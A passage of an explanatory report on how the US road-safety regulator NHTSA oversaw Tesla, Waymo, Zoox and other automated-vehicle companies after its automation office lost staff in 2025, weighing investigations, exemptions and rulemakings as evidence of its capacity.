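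Cantwell blamed DOGE for the agency's losses, but her figure of four people does not show why the office was so small. The three dismissals would explain it, but so could resignations. If each of the seven employees had independently had a 28% chance of leaving, the rate for NHTSA as a whole, the office would have had four people or fewer about 31% of the time. She also did not say which month the figure was from, so it could date from before Bredar's order or after the resignations.

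The Senate confirmed Morrison on 18 September 2025. In a March 2026 report to Congress on its automated driving work, NHTSA described his priorities, its research and three new rulemakings, but did not say how many people worked in the Office of Automation Safety.

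## Federal oversight of automated vehicles after the cuts

By December 2026, NHTSA had opened several investigations into Tesla and Waymo and had granted an important exemption within a year of the request. The cuts to its automation office had not obviously led to the weaker scrutiny of driverless cars that some of the fired workers expected, or to slower decisions on the approvals that companies wanted.

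NHTSA staff outside the Office of Automation Safety run the investigations, so the investigations are weak evidence about the effects of the office's three dismissals. They are better evidence about the effects of the much larger wave of resignations. Exemptions and new rules are closer to the office's own work.

### Full Self-Driving

NHTSA had been investigating Full Self-Driving in poor visibility for four months when the firings began. On 18 March 2026 its Office of Defects Investigation upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis and widened it from 2.4 million cars to 3.2 million, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Such an upgrade typically comes before a recall, as Electrek noted in *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

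By then investigators had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Full Self-Driving relies on cameras alone, and Tesla's software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades their view and warn the driver. In the crashes investigators reviewed, it either failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla told them that a later update might have affected three of the nine. Tesla also described gaps in its data that, in the investigators' view, could have led it to under-report such crashes.

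Tesla had started work on that update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the government. Yet when NHTSA closed the first phase of the investigation 17 months after opening it, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The next step was much more searching. On 2 July 2026 Tanya Topka, who directs the Office of Defects Investigation, sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). She asked for:

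- the miles Tesla's cars had driven each month in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help with the old complaint that crash counts mean little without mileage
- counts of how often the visibility software had raised false alarms or missed a real problem
- internal messages about a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us"
- the reasons for a 2024 change that turned a warning from red to yellow and removed its chime

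Topka also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each one implied that the system could do more than it can. In one, a driver asked whether he could text while using Full Self-Driving, and Musk answered yes, depending on the surrounding traffic.

This letter is strong evidence that the agency was still willing to question Tesla and knew enough to do so. Its staff had read the company's internal documents closely enough to ask how Tesla defined the "regressions" it measured. The letter does not show whether the agency had enough people to analyze the answers, which were due on 12 August.

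NHTSA opened a second large investigation in October 2025. It covers 2.9 million Teslas and concerns traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. The agency had 58 reports of such incidents, and more than 20 people had been hurt. Some months earlier, it had begun asking why Tesla apparently reported crashes late. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes both inquiries but gives no outcome for either.

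On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house near Houston at high speed and killed Martha Avila, a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that he had been using Tesla's driving technology. NHTSA responded promptly, opening a special crash investigation three days later, when it was still unclear whether the technology had played any role. This kind of scrutiny was not new, as the agency had opened 46 such investigations into Teslas over the previous decade.

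Critics wanted the agency to do more about drivers who stop paying attention. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wrote to Duffy about an NBC News report on 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera, or when drivers wear sunglasses or hats to defeat it. The agency did not immediately respond to Reuters.

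Topka had already raised part of this in July. She asked Tesla which activities it considers acceptable while the system is driving, what misuse it had planned for, and what it had done to prevent it. One of her 15 examples was a video, shared by Musk, of a driver who leaned back and said he could take a nap. But her investigation is about poor visibility, and drivers can also fall asleep when visibility is good. Krishnamoorthi's complaint is fair to that extent, though the agency was not ignoring the problem.

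Outsiders can check little of this. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson found three more fatal crashes in federal filings that listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged, but redactions limit what the public can learn from those filings.

### Robotaxis

In May 2025, a few weeks before Tesla planned to launch a robotaxi service in Austin, Topka emailed the company a long list of questions. He asked how the robotaxi software differed from the version of Full Self-Driving under investigation, who would supervise the cars, and how the cars would handle glare and fog. Tesla had until 19 June to answer or face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Electrek obtained the email, and Newsio reposted Electrek's article with the full list of questions.

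She also asked whether Tesla used a safety case and requested the names of those who decided that the system was safe enough. One of the fired engineers had said the government would struggle to understand this subject. Three months after the firings, NHTSA clearly still had someone who knew what to ask. But Tesla did not need the agency's approval to put compliant cars on the road, so the questions could inform a later investigation but not delay the launch.

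NHTSA also opened a preliminary investigation into Waymo in October 2025, after reports that its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December to fix their software. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. In January 2026 the agency opened another investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

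Waymo's school bus fix may not have worked. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations had happened after the company said it had finished updating its cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Staff shortages might explain why NHTSA took a year after the update to question it, but so might the time it takes for enough new incidents to build up.

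NHTSA also scrutinized smaller companies. On 6 May 2026 it began investigating Avride after staff reviewed video and the company's own crash reports. Avride's cars had crashed in Texas while changing lanes or responding to other vehicles and obstacles. The law firm Covington describes the case on its blog, Inside Global Tech (2026).

On 3 September 2026, Tesla started commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the cars met every applicable federal standard, and the agency opened an audit of that claim the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will consider how far Tesla relied on its judgment that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment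 of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) treats the 1,000 as cars that Tesla was already deploying, which does not fit the agency's description of a small number in service.

If Tesla is right, it does not need an exemption and can avoid the annual cap on exempt vehicles. Tesla's position looks doubtful, however, because in June 2026 NHTSA proposed removing the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brakes from vehicles that no human will ever drive. That change would hardly be needed if those vehicles were already outside the requirement. The agency said in September that existing standards would stay in force until it finished rewriting them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). Morrison said the agency supported automated vehicles but had to make sure companies followed the law.

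Tesla has since answered the agency's 21 questions. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of its reply contains no information. NHTSA opened the audit about as early as it could, but this does not take the cars off the road. Its earlier audit of Zoox, which had also certified a robotaxi without manual controls, lasted more than two years.

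A petitioner asked NHTSA on 23 September to investigate Tesla robotaxis, both Cybercabs and Model Ys, for speeding in active school zones. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the request. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes.

### Exemptions and new rules

In April 2025 Duffy announced the AV Framework, a plan to keep existing automated vehicles safe, remove what he considered unnecessary rules, and help companies deploy commercially. Two changes took effect quickly. NHTSA loosened the Standing General Order, mostly to make reporting less work for companies. Inside Global Tech calls these revisions modest. NHTSA also opened its exemption program for research and demonstrations, previously used only for imports, to American-built vehicles.

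Zoox received the first domestic exemption under that program in August 2025, and the agency closed its audit of the company at the same time. Inside Global Tech says the program does not let companies charge for rides, although ABC News reported that the exemption allowed Zoox to operate commercially. Inside Global Tech's account is more convincing because Zoox applied in September 2025 for a different exemption that does let companies charge.

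That second kind of exemption, called Part 555 after its governing regulation, has the 2,500-vehicle cap. NHTSA generally has to find that the exemption serves the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as a compliant one. In June 2025 the agency promised to decide these requests faster. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that the agency asked for public comments on Zoox's application in March 2026, received more than a hundred, and approved the application in July.

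Zoox waited about ten months for its exemption. Earlier requests had languished until manufacturers withdrew them, according to Foley & Lardner's *Driving Into 2026*, and before the cuts NHTSA had granted only one for an automated vehicle. Zoox's approval is a single case, but it is evidence against the prediction that losing automation staff would hold up the industry. The administration had made exemptions a priority, and a small office can work quickly on one application if its managers let other work wait.

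NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary program for automated vehicles, on 26 June 2026. It cited industry comments suggesting that few companies would join and safety advocates' concern that a voluntary program would not be comprehensive enough. That concern could equally have been a reason to make the program mandatory. The agency said it was working on guidance to speed up exemptions.

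The withdrawal of AV STEP looks like a policy choice that the administration would probably have made even with the office fully staffed. Neither of the reasons cited was about staffing, and the administration had announced its own framework more than a year earlier. A shortage of staff might still have made the program easier to abandon, since it would have given the office much more to review.

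NHTSA made progress on adapting existing standards to vehicles without driver controls. Its March 2026 report to Congress listed three new rulemakings of this kind, covering four standards. The agency proposed changes to three of those standards that same month and issued two more proposals on other standards by the end of June.

| Standard | Subject | Proposed change for vehicles without driver controls | Proposed |
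|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | gear display | no need to show the gear to a driver | 16 March 2026 |
| 103 and 104 | windshield defrosting and wiping | exempt | 16 March 2026 |
| 110 | tire information label | place it on the left side, not the "driver's side" | 1 April 2026 |
| 135 | brakes | no hand or foot control, same stopping distances | 26 June 2026 |
| 108 | lighting | still to come when Inside Global Tech reviewed the year so far | not by late June 2026 |

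By September the agency had begun eight rulemakings in a year, including one on lighting, Xinhua reported. In June it had also published 14 final rules that removed obsolete text from its regulations. Those 14 rules were simple, but the agency must still have had enough staff to write rules.

The proposals remove obstacles for vehicles with no driver, but they do not test how well the software drives. NHTSA acknowledged this in the brake proposal, saying that whether a vehicle brakes at the right moment is a separate question. A car that brakes properly on command but fails to detect a pedestrian could still meet all the revised standards.

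This gap existed before the agency lost automation experts, when it had neither such a standard nor the methods to write one. A presidential order from January 2025 also discourages new safety requirements, however many engineers an agency has, by requiring ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one. NHTSA continued to research simulation, sensor failures and ways to test automated driving with a mix of real and virtual objects. In June 2026 the United States voted for an international technical regulation on automated driving, but the regulation has no legal force in the country unless NHTSA starts its own rulemaking.

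Federal oversight of driver assistance is weaker. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed two fatal crashes on drivers who had relied too heavily on Level 2 systems, and recommended that NHTSA regulate such systems. NHTSA had not responded by early summer. The recommendation is a more serious criticism than the number of staff lost, because the board investigated specific deaths and identified a missing rule.

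### Did investigations slow down?

NHTSA was slow long before it lost a quarter of its staff. It aimed to finish a preliminary investigation within 120 days and an engineering analysis in less than a year. The Transportation Department's inspector general sampled 35 investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that 33 had missed their deadlines, Motor1 reported. Global News reported that 26 of the 27 sampled investigations from 2018 to 2019 were late, which leaves seven of eight for 2021.

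The auditors also found that investigators had not followed the procedures for assessing the risk from a possible defect in all eight of the 2021 cases, according to Automotive Report's *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes*. A missed deadline in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the cuts did damage. A fair comparison would need completion times for a similar sample of cases since February 2025, which the published figures do not include.

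The timing of the Full Self-Driving case suggests that the cuts may have slowed it, but does not prove it. Investigators took 517 days to upgrade the case after opening it, against a target of 120. The target date was 14 February 2025, and the firings came that evening, so the case would have been late even without them. Losing colleagues could have lengthened the 397 days that followed, and could also explain why Topka's first detailed request came 106 days after the upgrade. But the agency's earlier Autopilot investigation took about three years, and its staff was growing for much of that time.

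The Waymo school bus investigation led to a recall about two months after it opened. Waymo fixed its software voluntarily, apparently early in the investigation. The speed of a case depends on the company as well as the agency, and a quick recall has limited value if the cars keep passing school buses.

Foley & Lardner counted more than 30 investigations that NHTSA had opened or upgraded between January 2025 and the firm's review, and called the agency "highly active". These investigations cover every kind of defect, including faulty backup cameras. The count shows that the agency kept working, but not how many people were assigned to each investigation.

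The firm's other figures suggest that the pace of new investigations may even have slowed. It says NHTSA opened about 33 investigations in fiscal 2025, more than 20 of them since the start of 2025. If "more than 20" means 21 to 24, the agency opened 9 to 12 in the last three months of 2024, or 3 to 4 a month, and then 2.3 to 2.7 a month through September 2025, a fall of 11% to 42%. But three months is a short baseline, both totals are approximate, and a change of administration could slow new cases even without cuts.

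Other changes may have increased the number of investigations. NHTSA had a Senate-confirmed administrator for only five months between January 2017 and September 2025, so Morrison's arrival may have made it easier to open politically awkward cases. There was also more to investigate. The number of Teslas covered by the visibility investigation grew by a third between the investigation's opening and its upgrade, and a car without a steering wheel was carrying paying passengers in Austin. NHTSA could therefore have as many open cases as before and still be falling behind.
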